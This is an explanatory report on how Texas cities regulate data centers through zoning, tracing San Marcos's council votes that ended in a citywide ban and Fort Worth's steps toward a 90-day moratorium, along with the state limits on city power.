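# The San Marcos data center ban and the Fort Worth moratorium push: what Texas cities can do through zoning

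## What do Texas cities control, and what does the state control?

Two Texas cities are using their powers over land to try to restrict data centers, the computing facilities behind cloud services and artificial intelligence. The state leaves the electric grid and air permits to its own agencies and regulators. On June 16, 2026, the city council of San Marcos, which lies between Austin and San Antonio, voted 4–3 to make data centers ineligible in every zoning district. This made San Marcos the first Texas city to ban them, as Ma (2026) reported in *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers*. On July 9, five members of the Fort Worth City Council called for a moratorium, a temporary stop on new data center development. Michael Crain confirmed his support the same day and Deborah Peoples endorsed the idea on social media, bringing the total to seven of eleven members, according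 to KERA News' *Majority of Fort Worth council members call for data center moratorium* (2026). A Fort Worth moratorium could begin in February 2027 at the earliest.

### Data centers in Texas

A data center is a building that houses servers, storage and networking equipment. Fort Worth's first dates from 2000, according to the city's public information page, *Data Centers*. Such buildings drew little attention for most of the time since. Most of the disputed ones are large campuses for AI and cloud computing. In *An unprecedented data center boom means new challenges for Texas*, Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026) compared the facilities whose power needs they could find. They found that the average planned facility will need five times the capacity of the average existing one. A campus under construction in Abilene is planned to use up to 1,200 megawatts, enough for roughly a third of the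 households in Houston.

The number of data centers in Texas depends on what is counted. There is no government register, so journalists and researchers rely on commercial databases. The Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers* used one of these, Data Center Map, in February 2026 and found 296 operating in Texas and 170 planned, a total second only to Virginia's. Foxhall and colleagues merged two databases, removed duplicates, added data centers they had found themselves, and counted at least 248 planned. By September 2, The Texas Tribune (2026) had counted at least 596 operating and planned data centers combined.

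The newest and largest count comes from Cleanview's *Data centers in Texas* (2026), which listed 815 data centers on November 9: 171 operating, 119 under construction and 525 planned. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counts individual buildings and groups them into 262 campuses. Other directories count facilities, and a facility may be a few rooms in a shared building. This probably explains most of the mismatch, including the gap between 248 planned sites and 525 planned buildings. Counting by building lowers the operating total, because small facilities can share a building, and raises the planned total, because a single campus can hold several halls.

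The queue to connect to the grid is longer than any of these lists. ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, had nearly 2,000 projects waiting in September, roughly 90 percent of them data centers. Some are speculative, and ERCOT does not expect all of them to be built, but the Texas Tribune took the queue as a strong sign that its own count was too low.

### Zoning

Zoning divides a city's land into districts and sets rules for what owners may build and do in each. The Texas Legislature authorizes zoning in *Local Government Code Chapter 211*, which lets a city council regulate the height and size of buildings, how much of a lot they cover, and where in the city land may be used for business, industry, housing or other purposes. The rules must be uniform for each kind of building within a district but may differ between districts. The chapter's stated purpose is to promote public health,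 safety, morals or general welfare.

Many cities list their rules on uses in a land use matrix, a table with a row for each use and a column for each district. Each cell shows whether the use is allowed for any owner there ("by right"), needs a permit, or is prohibited. The permit is usually called a specific use permit or conditional use permit, and the council grants or refuses it project by project. On April 21, 2026, the San Marcos council backed a version of its data center row that confined data centers to High Industrial areas and required council approval for each one, according to Community Impact's *San Marcos council advances increased data center restrictions*. On June 16, it chose to prohibit them in every district.

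If a city's zoning code doesn't list data centers, the city has to regulate them under an existing category, which can be permissive. Dallas treats them as a form of communications exchange facility, which an owner may build by right in many non-residential and mixed-use districts, according to KERA News' *Dallas could be next Texas city to regulate data center land use* (2026). Fort Worth applies its ordinary industrial standards. A city that wants control over data centers therefore starts by defining them as a separate use. Paris, in northeast Texas, did so with *Ordinance No. 2026-027* (2026), which created permitted and specific-use-permit classes for data centers and adopted a manual of development standards.

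Chapter 211 also requires zoning rules to accord with a city's comprehensive plan, its long-range policy for growth. The rules must serve a list of aims that includes safety from fire, less congested streets, and adequate transportation, water, sewers, schools and parks. The usual complaints about data centers concern water and electricity. The list includes water but not electricity, though a city lawyer could argue that electricity falls under its final item, "other public requirements". San Marcos included its new data center rule in a wider revision of its development code. The City of San Marcos' *Land Development Code Updates* described the revision as partly a way to carry out the city's comprehensive plan, Vision SMTX, and partly a response to new types of development.

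The procedure for changing zoning is deliberately slow. A home-rule city (explained below) must appoint a zoning commission, and the council may not act on a zoning change until it has the commission's final report. The council must also hold a public hearing and publish notice of it more than two weeks ahead. If the owners of at least 20 percent of the land under a proposed change object in writing, the change needs the votes of three-fourths of all council members. Owners of at least 20 percent of the land within 200 feet of it can usually force the same vote. The commission only advises the council, but its advice can affect the politics. Fort Worth's commission voted 7–4 on July 8 against data center rules that city staff had drafted, and the five council members called for a moratorium the next day.

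Most zoning fights concern one site. A developer buys land in a district that excludes the project and asks the council to rezone it, and the council may refuse. The Austin Chronicle followed two such requests in February 2026. Round Rock's council unanimously rezoned about 30 acres for a single 75-megawatt building, and five days later San Marcos voted 5–2 against annexing and rezoning land for a five-building campus. Bobby Levinski of the Data Center Action Coalition, which opposed the San Marcos project, called zoning "the one point where communities still have an ability to say 'No'". A refusal settles only that application, and the San Marcos developer could reapply after six months. A prohibition in the matrix, by contrast, covers every site in the city until a council changes the code.

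### Home rule and its limits

Chapter 211 gives zoning power to cities in general, but home-rule cities have more freedom to act without state authorization. A home-rule city has more than 5,000 people and has adopted its own charter. Ma put the number in Texas at 352, including San Marcos. These cities get their powers from the Texas Constitution and do not need grants of power from the Legislature, according to a January 2026 presentation from the Texas City Attorneys Association (2026). The remaining cities, about three-quarters of the total, are general-law cities, most of them with fewer than 5,000 people. The handbook chapter *Local Government in Texas* explains that they may do only what a statute authorizes. In a dispute, a general-law city therefore has to find a state law that permits what it did, while the opponent of a home-rule city has to find one that forbids it.

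Preemption occurs when state law overrides a local rule. The Texas Constitution bars city ordinances that conflict with state law. The Texas Legal Guide's *Article XI, Section 5 of the Texas Constitution* cites a 2018 case against the city of Laredo in which the Texas Supreme Court restated that bar. HB 2127, a 2023 law that critics nicknamed the "Death Star," goes further and bars local rules in fields that the state already regulates.

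The Legislature can also limit cities' zoning power directly. One section of chapter 211 requires cities to list licensed pawnshops as a permitted use in at least one zoning classification and forbids them to require a specific use permit for a pawnshop. In 2025 lawmakers made city zoning of apartments and mixed-use housing subject to a separate chapter of state rules. Chapter 211 gives data centers no such protection, so San Marcos can argue that it may exclude them. The Legislature could end that argument with a statute as short as the pawnshop section.

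Cities also generally cannot apply a new ban or pause to projects already under way, because vested rights hold a city to the rules in force when a developer filed the first permit application for a project. Fort Worth states that its moratorium would not apply to vested projects, approved projects or those with zoning applications already submitted.

### A zoned city, an unzoned city and a county

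San Marcos could pass its ban because it had home rule and a zoning code with a matrix to amend. Houston has home rule but no zoning. It can enforce building codes and set terms for its water service, but it has no zoning districts from which to exclude a use. Alvin, a smaller city south of Houston, is in the same position. Its council passed a resolution opposing data centers within the city limits, but its assistant city manager, Dixie Roberts, told Ma that such resolutions "do not have a lot of meat". Alvin's officials hope the Legislature will give cities like theirs more protection.

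Counties govern unincorporated land, which is land outside any city, and have less power than cities do. They usually cannot zone, although the Texas Legislature's *Local Government Code Chapter 231* grants them zoning authority in particular places, such as part of Padre Island on the Gulf coast. A county can refuse a developer a tax break, but the developer may build anyway. When the commissioners of Hays County, which contains most of San Marcos, wanted to pause data centers because of water scarcity, they passed a nonbinding resolution.

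This gap matters because about half of the 248 planned data centers that Foxhall and colleagues counted would be built on unincorporated land. When San Marcos adopted its ban, no data center project was pending inside the city, but developers had proposed at least two in the unincorporated parts of Hays County around it. The problem is milder in Fort Worth, where four proposed projects are inside the city limits and two more are in its extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ), the belt of unincorporated land around a city where the city has some development powers but cannot zone.

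### Who decides what

Inside the city limits, authority over a single data center is split among several bodies. The City of Fort Worth lists four powers of its own and assigns the rest to the state:

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Location, height, setbacks and landscaping | City, through zoning |
| Noise | City |
| Terms of city water and sewer service | City, as a utility |
| City tax breaks and other local incentives | City |
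| Connection to the electric grid, and grid reliability | Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) and ERCOT |
| Air permits | Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) |
| Statewide water planning | Texas Water Development Board |
| State tax exemptions and incentives | Texas Comptroller and the state's Economic Development and Tourism Office |

The city's control is weakest over electricity. Fort Worth says it has no direct control over whether or how a data center connects to the grid. Those decisions are up to ERCOT, the PUC, which oversees ERCOT, and Oncor, which owns the local power lines. The state is also adding laws on the subject, notably SB 6, a 2025 act on connecting very large electricity users. The city can still consider a project's ERCOT status and Oncor's support for it when deciding whether to offer a tax break. The division of control is a little different in Austin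 and San Antonio, which own their electric utilities and deal with large customers directly, though they too work within ERCOT's grid.

Control over water is more divided than the table suggests. The Water Development Board plans for the whole state, but utilities, special districts and river authorities govern how much water a given project may use. Fort Worth runs its own water utility and buys all its raw water from the Tarrant Regional Water District. As a utility, the city can attach conditions to service. On August 11, 2026, the council used this power, rather than zoning, to require new data centers in the utility's service area to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of steadily drawing more. The state has no such requirement, as Foxhall and colleagues noted.

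TCEQ issues the air permits for a data center's cooling towers, backup generators and any on-site gas turbines. Fort Worth staff answer complaints, inspect, and refer violations to the state agency. For a diesel generator behind a server hall, TCEQ regulates the exhaust and the city regulates the noise. Fort Worth has so far made little use of its power over noise, because its code exempts industrial districts from the city's maximum sound levels.

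## How did San Marcos ban data centers?

The San Marcos ban grew out of a dispute over one piece of land. Starting in early 2025, a developer sought the city's permission to build a data center on Francis Harris Lane, and the council turned him down twice. Council member Amanda Rodriguez, who had opposed the project throughout, then pushed for a citywide ban. The council rejected it in April 2026 but passed it in June, after one member changed his position.

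### The project on Francis Harris Lane

The developer, John Maberry, wanted to build the data center through his company, Highlander SM One, on about 200 acres beside the Hays Energy power station. He had first planned a 470-home subdivision there, but home developers showed too little interest, according to the San Marcos Daily Record's *Planning and Zoning votes against rezoning for AI data center*. Anthony Collins, editor of the Lockhart Post-Register, valued the data center project at $1.5 billion. When a resident asked Maberry in February 2025 who would own the data center, he said that was confidential. By that summer the company involved was publicly known to be CyrusOne, a large data center operator.

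Maberry needed several approvals. The existing zoning allowed houses, so the council had to rezone the site as Light Industrial. The city would also have to annex about 64 of the 199 acres because they lay outside the city limits, according to the Hays Free Press article *Proposed San Marcos data center stalled amid concerns* (2026).

The council also had to amend the Preferred Scenario Map before it could rezone the land, because Texas law requires zoning to accord with the comprehensive plan. The map is part of that plan, Vision SMTX, which the council adopted in October 2024, and it shows what kind of growth the city wants in each area. The city had placed the whole site in "Conservation/Cluster", a category meant for development with little effect on the natural environment. Maberry asked for "Commercial/Employment Low", which includes heavy industry as well as warehouses, offices and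 general commerce.

The city's planning and zoning commission voted 8–1 against both the map change and the rezoning in March 2025. The two items took up about four and a half hours of an almost eight-hour meeting. Residents had objected to the likely strain on water and electricity, and to noise, light, air pollution, harm to wildlife and lower property values. Commissioner Jim Garber called the turnout one of the biggest he had ever seen.

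Because the San Marcos commission had recommended denial, the council needed a supermajority of six of its seven members to approve the map change.

CyrusOne dropped out of the rezoning case after a contentious hearing, shortly before the council voted. The company told the city it wanted time to address people's concerns. Maberry said CyrusOne was still part of his plans and had only left the talks with the city to him, according to the San Marcos Daily Record's *Council blocks Highlander SM One Data Center zoning*. The council voted just after midnight, at the end of a meeting that began on August 19. Five members, including Mayor Jane Hughson, supported the map change. Rodriguez and Saul Gonzales opposed it, leaving the project one vote short.

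Maberry had offered the city a restrictive covenant, a binding agreement attached to the land, that would have let San Marcos limit the data center's noise, water use and power use. He argued that a vote against his project was "a vote for the county data center", because the power station and its transmission equipment had already attracted other developers. If he lost his place in line for electricity, he said, the next developer would build outside the city with no such limits.

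He had an interest in saying so, but the other projects proposed in unincorporated Hays County made the warning plausible. Matthew Mendoza, a council member who voted for the map change, accepted part of the argument. He expected someone to build on the site regardless and thought a data center next to a power station was better than families living there.

### The second refusal

Maberry applied again in October 2025, and his chances looked much better. On January 13, 2026, the planning commission reversed itself and recommended both the map change and the rezoning, as Community Impact's *San Marcos council to once again consider data center* (2026) reported. With the commission's support, he should have needed only four council votes instead of six. All five members who had voted for him in August still held their seats. Saul Gonzales, one of the two members who had opposed him, faced Josh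 Paselk in a runoff on December 13, according to the San Marcos Daily Record's *Mendoza retains seat, Gonzales vs. Paselk runoff set*, and by February Paselk had replaced Gonzales on the council.

The council took up the map change on February 17. Hundreds of people gathered outside. *San Marcos City Council denies data center plans* (Milliorn, 2026) reports more than 100 speakers and almost five hours of public comment, while Hays Free Press reported more than four hours. Collins reported nearly nine hours of testimony, which probably includes the council's own debate and other business.

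Maberry told the council that he had worked with the city over the past year to halve the project's planned water use, then halve it again. He also promised to stay below the noise limits in the city's ordinance. He said the city could enforce these promises by seeking a court order against violations, and the data center would submit a monthly bill as proof of its water use. The San Marcos Daily Record reported these statements in *Council denies Maberry data center*. According to Hays Free Press, Jessica Bunting, a resident who opposed the data center, told the council that the project's backers claimed it would use only 75,000 gallons of water a day.

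Council member Lorenzo Gonzalez (not Saul Gonzales) moved to postpone the decision to March 31. Developers had proposed other data centers nearby, and he thought the council should know what would happen to those before it voted on this one. His motion failed 3–4. Just before 2:30 a.m. on February 18, the council voted 5–2 to deny the map change, with Gonzalez and Mendoza voting against denial.

Hughson, Alyssa Garza and Shane Scott had supported the project in August but now voted to stop it. Garza said she had not received enough information to be comfortable voting yes. She also complained that the detailed agenda packet had appeared on the city's website only on the day of the vote; staff replied that they had posted it as soon as it was ready. Hughson had questions about the water needed to generate the project's electricity. Paselk, the new member, said the consensus among residents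 had changed his vote, but he worried about how the city would pay its bills without new revenue and called the data center a "golden goose egg". Some members of the majority were therefore rejecting this project at this time without having decided against data centers in general.

The Daily Record, Hays Free Press and Milliorn all identify the item that the council denied in February as the map amendment. Ma wrote that the council rejected Maberry's request for annexation, and the Austin Chronicle described the vote as one on annexation and rezoning. Annexation was a separate process. In August 2025 the council had unanimously approved annexing part of the site on the first of two required readings, and Maberry was free to withdraw from it. The project needed annexation, but the council could stop it by denying the map amendment alone, because the land could not be rezoned without that amendment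 and a data center could not be built there without rezoning.

The six-month wait before Maberry could request another map amendment would end in the middle of August 2026.

### From stricter rules to a ban

While the council was dealing with Maberry, the city was also revising its Land Development Code. City staff had proposed listing data centers separately in the land use matrix, according to Community Impact's May 2026 San Marcos edition. The revision had begun before the council decided what that listing should allow, and Hughson said staff had prepared the document "quite some time ago". Because the code amendment was already before the council, it was a convenient way to regulate data centers throughout the city.

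On April 21 the council worked through a series of changes to the proposal. The San Marcos Daily Record's *City updates code as data center proposal sparks community response* gave the votes:

| Motion on April 21, 2026 | Proposed by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow data centers only in High Industrial districts, and only with council approval | Hughson | Passed 6–1 |
| Prohibit data centers in every district | Rodriguez | Failed 3–4 |
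| Require 200 feet between a data center and its property line, and 1,000 feet between it and homes, schools, hotels and certain other uses | Rodriguez | Passed 6–1 |
| Forbid the use of drinking water for cooling | Rodriguez | Passed 7–0 |

Members also agreed informally that a developer whose map amendment failed should wait a year, instead of six months, before trying again. They then postponed the whole code revision for a second time.

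Rodriguez voted for Hughson's motion only because she thought it improved the existing draft. She said she had once thought that confining data centers to heavy industrial land might be enough, but residents and organizers had told her in meeting after meeting that they wanted more. Hughson, Paselk, Mendoza and Lorenzo Gonzalez voted down her ban. Several reports, including Ma's, date this defeat to March, but Community Impact and the Daily Record place it at the April meeting. The council had already postponed the item once by then, and Rodriguez may have raised the idea of a ban at the earlier meeting.

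For the next eight weeks, San Marcos looked likely to adopt strict rules that would still allow a data center. By May the draft also included a 60-decibel noise limit, according to the San Antonio Current, which drew on reporting by the Austin television station KXAN. Hughson told KXAN that she wanted the council to decide on each project and did not want to "cut them out forever".

At the final vote on June 16, Gonzalez moved to reconsider the ban, and Garza seconded the motion. The council passed the ban 4–3 and adopted it with the rest of the code revision, according to Community Impact's *San Marcos council votes to prohibit data centers in all zoning districts*. Hughson, Paselk and Mendoza voted no.

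Gonzalez explained himself the next day in a statement reported by the San Antonio television station KSAT. He said he had been open to data centers because a large new taxpayer might help families in San Marcos, where many live paycheck to paycheck and most children qualify for free or reduced-price school lunches. But the residents he hoped to help cared less about "the speculative promise of future revenue" than about their neighborhoods, health and safety. He denied voting against economic development and said a project should clearly benefit people who already live in the city.

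The newspapers named the dissenters in each of the four main votes. Since the council has seven members, those names are enough to work out how everyone voted:

| Member | Approve Maberry's map change, August 2025 | Deny his map change, February 2026 | Ban data centers, April 2026 | Ban data centers, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda Rodriguez | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alyssa Garza | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
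| Shane Scott | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lorenzo Gonzalez | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Jane Hughson (mayor) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Matthew Mendoza | Yes | No | No | No |
| Saul Gonzales (2025), then Josh Paselk (2026) | No (Gonzales) | Yes (Paselk) | No (Paselk) | No (Paselk) |
| **Result** | **5–2, failed** | **5–2, passed** | **3–4, failed** | **4–3, passed** |

Only Rodriguez opposed data centers in every vote. Gonzalez would not reject Maberry's project in February, but four months later he cast the vote that banned all future data centers. Hughson and Paselk voted to reject the project but opposed the ban because they wanted to keep the option of approving a better one.

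### What the ban does

The ordinance defines data centers in the city's code and bars them from every zoning district. A developer can no longer win approval by finding the right site or offering better terms, because the council has no permit to grant. Rodriguez stressed this point to The University Star, the student newspaper at Texas State University in San Marcos. A developer with land in a High Industrial district could have asked the council for permission under the April version, but after June would first have to persuade the council to amend the code.

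The two versions may differ little in how much land they affect. Rodriguez said that San Marcos had only a few heavy industrial districts left, so Hughson's rule would have closed most of the city to data centers. The more important difference is political. Hughson's rule would have brought each new proposal back to the council for public comment and a vote, and opponents of data centers would have had to win every time. The ban also made the new rules on setbacks, noise and cooling water largely irrelevant, since there would be no new data centers to follow them.

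The ban's reach depends on how the city defines a data center. Ma, Community Impact and The University Star all reported the ban without quoting the definition or mentioning a minimum size. The definition matters to hospitals, banks and universities, which often keep servers in their own buildings. Zoning codes commonly treat these server rooms as an accessory use, meaning one that serves the site's main activity, and regulate them along with that activity. A definition limited to buildings whose main purpose is computing would exclude those rooms, but a broader one could make it unclear whether the ban covers a large server hall on a corporate or hospital campus. In the debates these reports covered, council members argued about large industrial campuses, not server rooms of this kind.

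The ban stopped no pending project inside the city, since the council had already refused Maberry's. But it left him little to gain from his right to reapply in August, because data centers would be ineligible on his land even if a later council changed the map and rezoned it as Light Industrial. City zoning, including the ban, does not apply to the 64 acres outside the city limits unless San Marcos annexes them.

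### The arguments over the ban

Supporters mainly argued that San Marcos lacks the water and infrastructure for data centers and that its residents do not want them. Rodriguez told KXAN that the city "just can't handle it" and that she had heard steadily growing disapproval for more than a year. Bobby Levinski, a lawyer for the environmental group Save Our Springs Alliance, said that regional water plans did not include the demand from the data centers now arriving at the same time. Collins also reported the argument that data centers provide few permanent jobs.

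The crowds at council meetings are weak evidence of what the whole city wants. Hughson pointed out in August 2025 that some residents supported Maberry's project, including people who had not spoken or written to the council. But there is little reason to think the crowd's views differed greatly from the public's. Ma reported that most Texans oppose building data centers in their own communities. Zachary Tyndall, a member of the Data Center Action Coalition, was pleased with the council's change of direction and did not much mind whether members had "a true change of heart" or gave in to pressure.

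Hughson objected to the ban mainly because data centers may improve. If cooling systems came to need less water, for example, a city without a ban could accept a project on good terms. She also wanted the council to approve each project, so San Marcos could still have rejected any of them. A later council can amend the matrix again if the technology changes, which weakens her argument. But developers are unlikely to spend money on designs and land in a city where the law must change before they can apply, and Garza said she hoped they would "read the room". The council might therefore never be asked to consider the better data center Hughson had in mind.

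Paselk's concern about revenue is harder to answer. Gonzalez called the financial benefits speculative, which was true in that no data center had yet paid San Marcos anything. But the city still had real needs, which the ban did not address. Its supporters accepted a possible loss of tax revenue to avoid harms they considered more likely.

Maberry's warning about the county also applies to the ban. A data center just outside the city could draw on the same aquifers and grid without paying San Marcos property tax or making it any promises about noise or water. Rodriguez answered that such projects still need things from cities. She said the developers of Cloudburst, a data center at the edge of San Marcos, were already talking about asking the city for treated wastewater. If she is right, the city keeps some bargaining power even over data centers it cannot zone. But it loses that power if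 a developer has another supplier, and Rodriguez herself wants the state to give counties more authority.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, attacked the ban on broader grounds. Dan Diorio, its vice president of state policy, told Ma that San Marcos was signaling that it was "closed for business" and that such measures discourage investment from other advanced industries as well as from data centers. The ban does discourage data center investment. His claim about other industries is a prediction about the city's reputation, since they can still build in San Marcos under the usual rules. A manufacturer might take the vote as a sign that the council could turn against its industry next, but Diorio offered no evidence in his statement that any had.

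### Since June

State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican, told Ma that he planned to challenge the ban as a violation of state law. No lawsuit appears to have followed by early December 2026, and there were no reports of the council amending or repealing the ban. Ma found that several other cities had asked San Marcos how it expected to survive a legal challenge.

The ban is also exposed to local politics, because it passed by a single vote. On November 3, 2026, four of the council's seven seats were on the ballot, including those of three of the ban's four supporters. Hays Free Press' *Candidates announced for November election, following filing deadline* listed the contests:

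| Seat | Holder's vote on the ban in June | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor | No (Hughson) | Amanda Rodriguez, Michael Ryan Thomason |
| Place 3 | Yes (Garza) | Alyssa Garza, Jane Hughson |
| Place 4 | Yes (Scott) | Shane Scott, Heather Hunter |
| Place 6, for one year | Yes (Rodriguez) | Juan Miguel Arredondo, Lisa Prewitt |

Hughson gave up the mayor's office to run for Garza's seat, which set one of the ban's main opponents against one of its supporters. Rodriguez ran for mayor, and her seat went to a special election.

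Gonzalez, Mendoza and Paselk were not on the ballot. If they hold to their June positions, one of them will support the ban and two will oppose it. Supporters therefore need to win three of the four contested seats to keep their majority, while opponents need two to gain a majority. Opponents might not repeal the ban outright, and could instead return to Hughson's April rule, with data centers in High Industrial districts and a council vote on each. Any such change would have to go through the planning commission first. If the commission recommended against it, and the council needed the same supermajority as it did for Maberry's map change in 2025, two members' votes against the change could be enough to keep the ban in place.

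## How did Fort Worth come to consider a moratorium?

Fort Worth already had several large data centers when residents began to organize against new ones. The City of Fort Worth counts four developments, with ten buildings and a combined footprint of more than 3 million square feet. One more facility was under construction, and four were proposed inside the city limits. The city had no zoning standards specific to data centers.

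### Two contested projects

Much of the opposition formed around two proposals. The larger is a $10 billion campus that Black Mountain, a local energy company, wants to build in southeast Fort Worth. The site plan shows four 68-foot-tall buildings with 2.2 million square feet of enclosed space and an electricity substation between them, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The council first rezoned land for the campus in 2025. Sue Weston, who owns a garden center beside it, says council members promised her that September to find a way to protect her land.

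Around February 11, 2026, the council delayed another rezoning vote on the project because of concerns about resources, land use and power, Texas Scorecard reported. Council members wanted to know more about the site plan. The city's Zoning Commission unanimously recommended that plan on April 8, according to GovTech's *$10B Fort Worth Data Center Gets Win From City Amid Pushback*. Black Mountain later asked the council to wait until December to consider its requests to rezone more land.

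The other project is a $1.1 billion data center that Edged Data Centers plans for Veale Ranch, in western Fort Worth. The council was due to vote on a 50 percent tax break for it on March 31, but put off the vote after dozens of speakers asked it to slow down. Many of the residents had assumed the deal was already done, according to CBS News' *Community pushback pauses Fort Worth vote on tax break*. The delay affected only the tax break, since the council had already rezoned 186 acres at the site.

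### The staff proposals

Michael Crain, whose council district includes the Edged site, asked City Manager Jay Chapa on March 23 for a detailed report on the city's data center policies (KERA News, *As Fort Worth prepares to hold ‘robust’ discussions on growing data centers*, 2026). Assistant City Manager Jesica McEachern presented the staff's response, *Data Center Development Regulations* (2026), on June 2. It covered zoning, noise, water and tax incentives. Staff had consulted data center developers and the city's own departments.

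Before the June 2 meeting, the 2871 Community Coalition, a neighborhood group, urged the city to consider a temporary moratorium, according to Benbrook Life. The group complained that city leaders had first discussed a data center ordinance about eight months earlier and still had not adopted one. After the presentation, activists gathered outside City Hall to call for a "defined pause".

The city held a two-hour open house on June 30, where residents could question staff about each part of the package. An online survey had drawn more than 900 responses by July 8. McEachern said residents were most concerned about setbacks, the minimum distances between data centers and neighboring property.

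### The Zoning Commission's vote

On July 8 the Zoning Commission voted 7–4 to recommend that the council reject the draft zoning rules. The commissioners thought the rules needed more work, and many wanted them to be stricter.

They objected to two parts of the draft in particular, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth Zoning Commission votes against data center restrictions*. It required only 250 feet between a data center building and nearby residential property, and it allowed data centers in all of the city's industrial districts, including light industrial ones. Commissioner Charles Edmonds also wanted the city to focus on the largest facilities and study how noise varies with size.

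Other commissioners found the draft unclear or rushed. The staff's slides said it would ban cryptocurrency mining as a data center's primary use, but the ordinance text banned mining in nonresidential areas. McEachern and a city attorney had to explain that the ban was total (KERA News, *Zoning commissioners deny data center rules*, 2026). Commissioner Jacob Wurman said the commission had spent four months on rules for the Stockyards, the city's historic cattle-trading district, and now felt "a little bit under the gun". Members considered postponing the item but voted it down.

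More than 20 residents spoke. The commission usually gives all opponents a combined seven minutes, but it waived that limit. Lydia Faith of the advocacy group Tarrant4Change wanted data centers allowed only in heavy industrial districts. She said the city's historically Black and Hispanic neighborhoods already had too many industrial sites. Ambika Sharma of the group 817 Gather asked for a moratorium and for setbacks of at least a mile.

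The draft was still much stricter than the existing industrial standards, which never require a setback of more than 50 feet beside homes. If the council followed the commission's advice and passed nothing else, those standards would stay in force.

### The July 9 letter

The next day, five council members signed a call for a temporary moratorium: Mayor Pro Tem Carlos Flores, Mia Hall, Chris Nettles, Elizabeth Beck and Jeanette Martinez (Mantas, *5 Fort Worth City Council members call for data center moratorium*).

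The signers were one short of a majority until Deborah Peoples endorsed the idea without reservation later that day, bringing the total to six. Crain also backed it that day, but he told KERA News only that he was open to a "short" moratorium if the city needed the time.

Crain said that nobody had asked him, Mayor Mattie Parker, Chris Jamieson, Macy Hill or Charlie Lauersdorf to sign, so the missing signatures are little indication of what the rest of the council thought. Their votes would matter later because adopting a moratorium takes three-fourths of the council, or nine members.

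The signers asked for more time to do research and consult the public before the council adopted permanent rules. They wrote that it was "far more important to get these regulations right than rushed", according to FOX 4's *Fort Worth data center moratorium requested by 5 council members*. They called noise, water, energy and the strain on infrastructure legitimate concerns, but also accepted that data centers can help the local economy and that healthcare, finance, cloud computing and artificial intelligence depend on them. Unlike San Marcos, which had just decided to keep data centers out, these members expected to let more in under better rules.

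"The end goal is regulation, not moratorium," Beck said in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth to consider starting lengthy data center moratorium process*. She suggested following the process the city had used to write its gas drilling ordinance. Beck, a lawyer, acknowledged that a moratorium might bring a lawsuit but considered the risk worth taking. Crain was more worried that doing nothing could invite the state to limit the city's powers further.

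Parker worried about the delay, saying it could leave the city without tighter restrictions for at least five months. At the time, the council could not vote to impose the moratorium until December at the earliest. The council had planned to vote on the zoning, noise and incentive proposals on August 11, but by July 13 Chapa had removed them from that day's agenda, leaving only the water rules.

Parker had a good argument, because vested rights meant that anyone who applied during the delay could build under the old industrial standards. The council could have passed the staff's draft in August and strengthened it later, and new applicants would at least have had to meet the 250-foot setback in the meantime. The case for waiting is mainly political. After passing one set of rules, the council might have been slow to return to the subject, and residents would have lost much of their leverage.

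### The votes of August 11

The council met on August 11 and voted after midnight, following hours of public comment. KERA News' *Data center moratorium takes first steps* and KERA News' *Newly formed commission set to advise Fort Worth on data center regulations* (2026) give the results:

| Decision | Vote | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Begin the legal process for a 90-day moratorium | Unanimous | Hearings and more votes, but no pause |
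| Require proof that the state has approved a data center's grid connection | 10–1 | Applies to new requests for predevelopment and building permits |
| Create the Data Center and Infrastructure Commission (DCIC) | 10–1, Macy Hill opposed | A study and a report to the council |
| Appoint Michael Slattery to chair the DCIC | 10–0, Hill recused | Slattery chooses the members |

Parker therefore voted to begin the process despite her worry about delay.

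Headlines such as KLIF's *Fort Worth City Council approves 90-day pause on new data center projects* (2026) and Courier Texas' *Fort Worth unanimously passes data center moratorium* reported a pause that the council had not approved. The city could still accept and approve applications the morning after the vote. The unanimous vote also did not guarantee a moratorium, since three members could block it at the final vote by changing their minds.

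Caleb Roberts, who directs the environmental group Downwinders at Risk, feared that developers would use the intervening months to push applications through. His concern is reasonable, because a zoning application already on file would exempt a project from the moratorium. The new requirement for proof of a grid connection might slow some developers, but KERA News described it as covering predevelopment and building permits, so a developer might still be able to avoid the moratorium by filing a zoning application early.

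The exemptions probably also protect much of the Black Mountain and Edged projects, which did much to start the campaign, because both companies already have industrial zoning for large sites. A moratorium probably wouldn't stop those two data centers, as some residents had hoped it would, but the council can still refuse the tax break and any further rezoning.

### Residents and industry

Residents' groups mostly welcomed the August vote, but some thought the council had acted too late. Kent DeCardenas told council members they should have begun studying a pause months earlier. Gary Hogan, an opponent of the Edged project, criticized the setbacks in the staff's draft and said none of them would want a data center 200 feet from their home. Krista Erbe of the 2871 Community Coalition said residents were not against growth and wanted "a seat at the table", according to FOX 4's *Fort Worth advances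 proposed data center moratorium following late-night public hearing*.

Beck told the crowd that data centers were a heavy industrial use but looked like office buildings. She thought this had helped developers place them next to neighborhoods without much notice and had made residents distrustful.

The industry's position is harder to establish. KERA News, FOX 4 and the Star-Telegram quoted residents and officials at length in their main reports on the July and August decisions, but no data center company. McEachern, a city official, told the Zoning Commission that companies were hearing the public's concerns and trying to design sites that would be better neighbors, but this secondhand account does not show what the companies thought of a moratorium.

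The clearest opposition came from Texas Policy Research, a policy group that does not represent the industry. In its July 30 letter to the council, *Proposed Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the group argued that Texans have a right to use their property for lawful purposes and that investors need predictable rules. A moratorium interrupts those rules, but Fort Worth was already preparing to replace its standards, so investors faced uncertainty with or without a pause.

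### The Data Center and Infrastructure Commission

Martinez had proposed the commission at the end of July to give residents more say. Almost 50 people spoke about it on August 11. Most of the dispute was over who would serve on it. Speakers wanted every member to live in Fort Worth, and some wanted the academic and industry experts to give advice without voting.

The council agreed to some of what they wanted. It raised the number of community representatives from three to five, out of eleven voting members, but it let the experts keep their votes and required them to be residents only "where feasible". Beck did not want to exclude good candidates who lived elsewhere.

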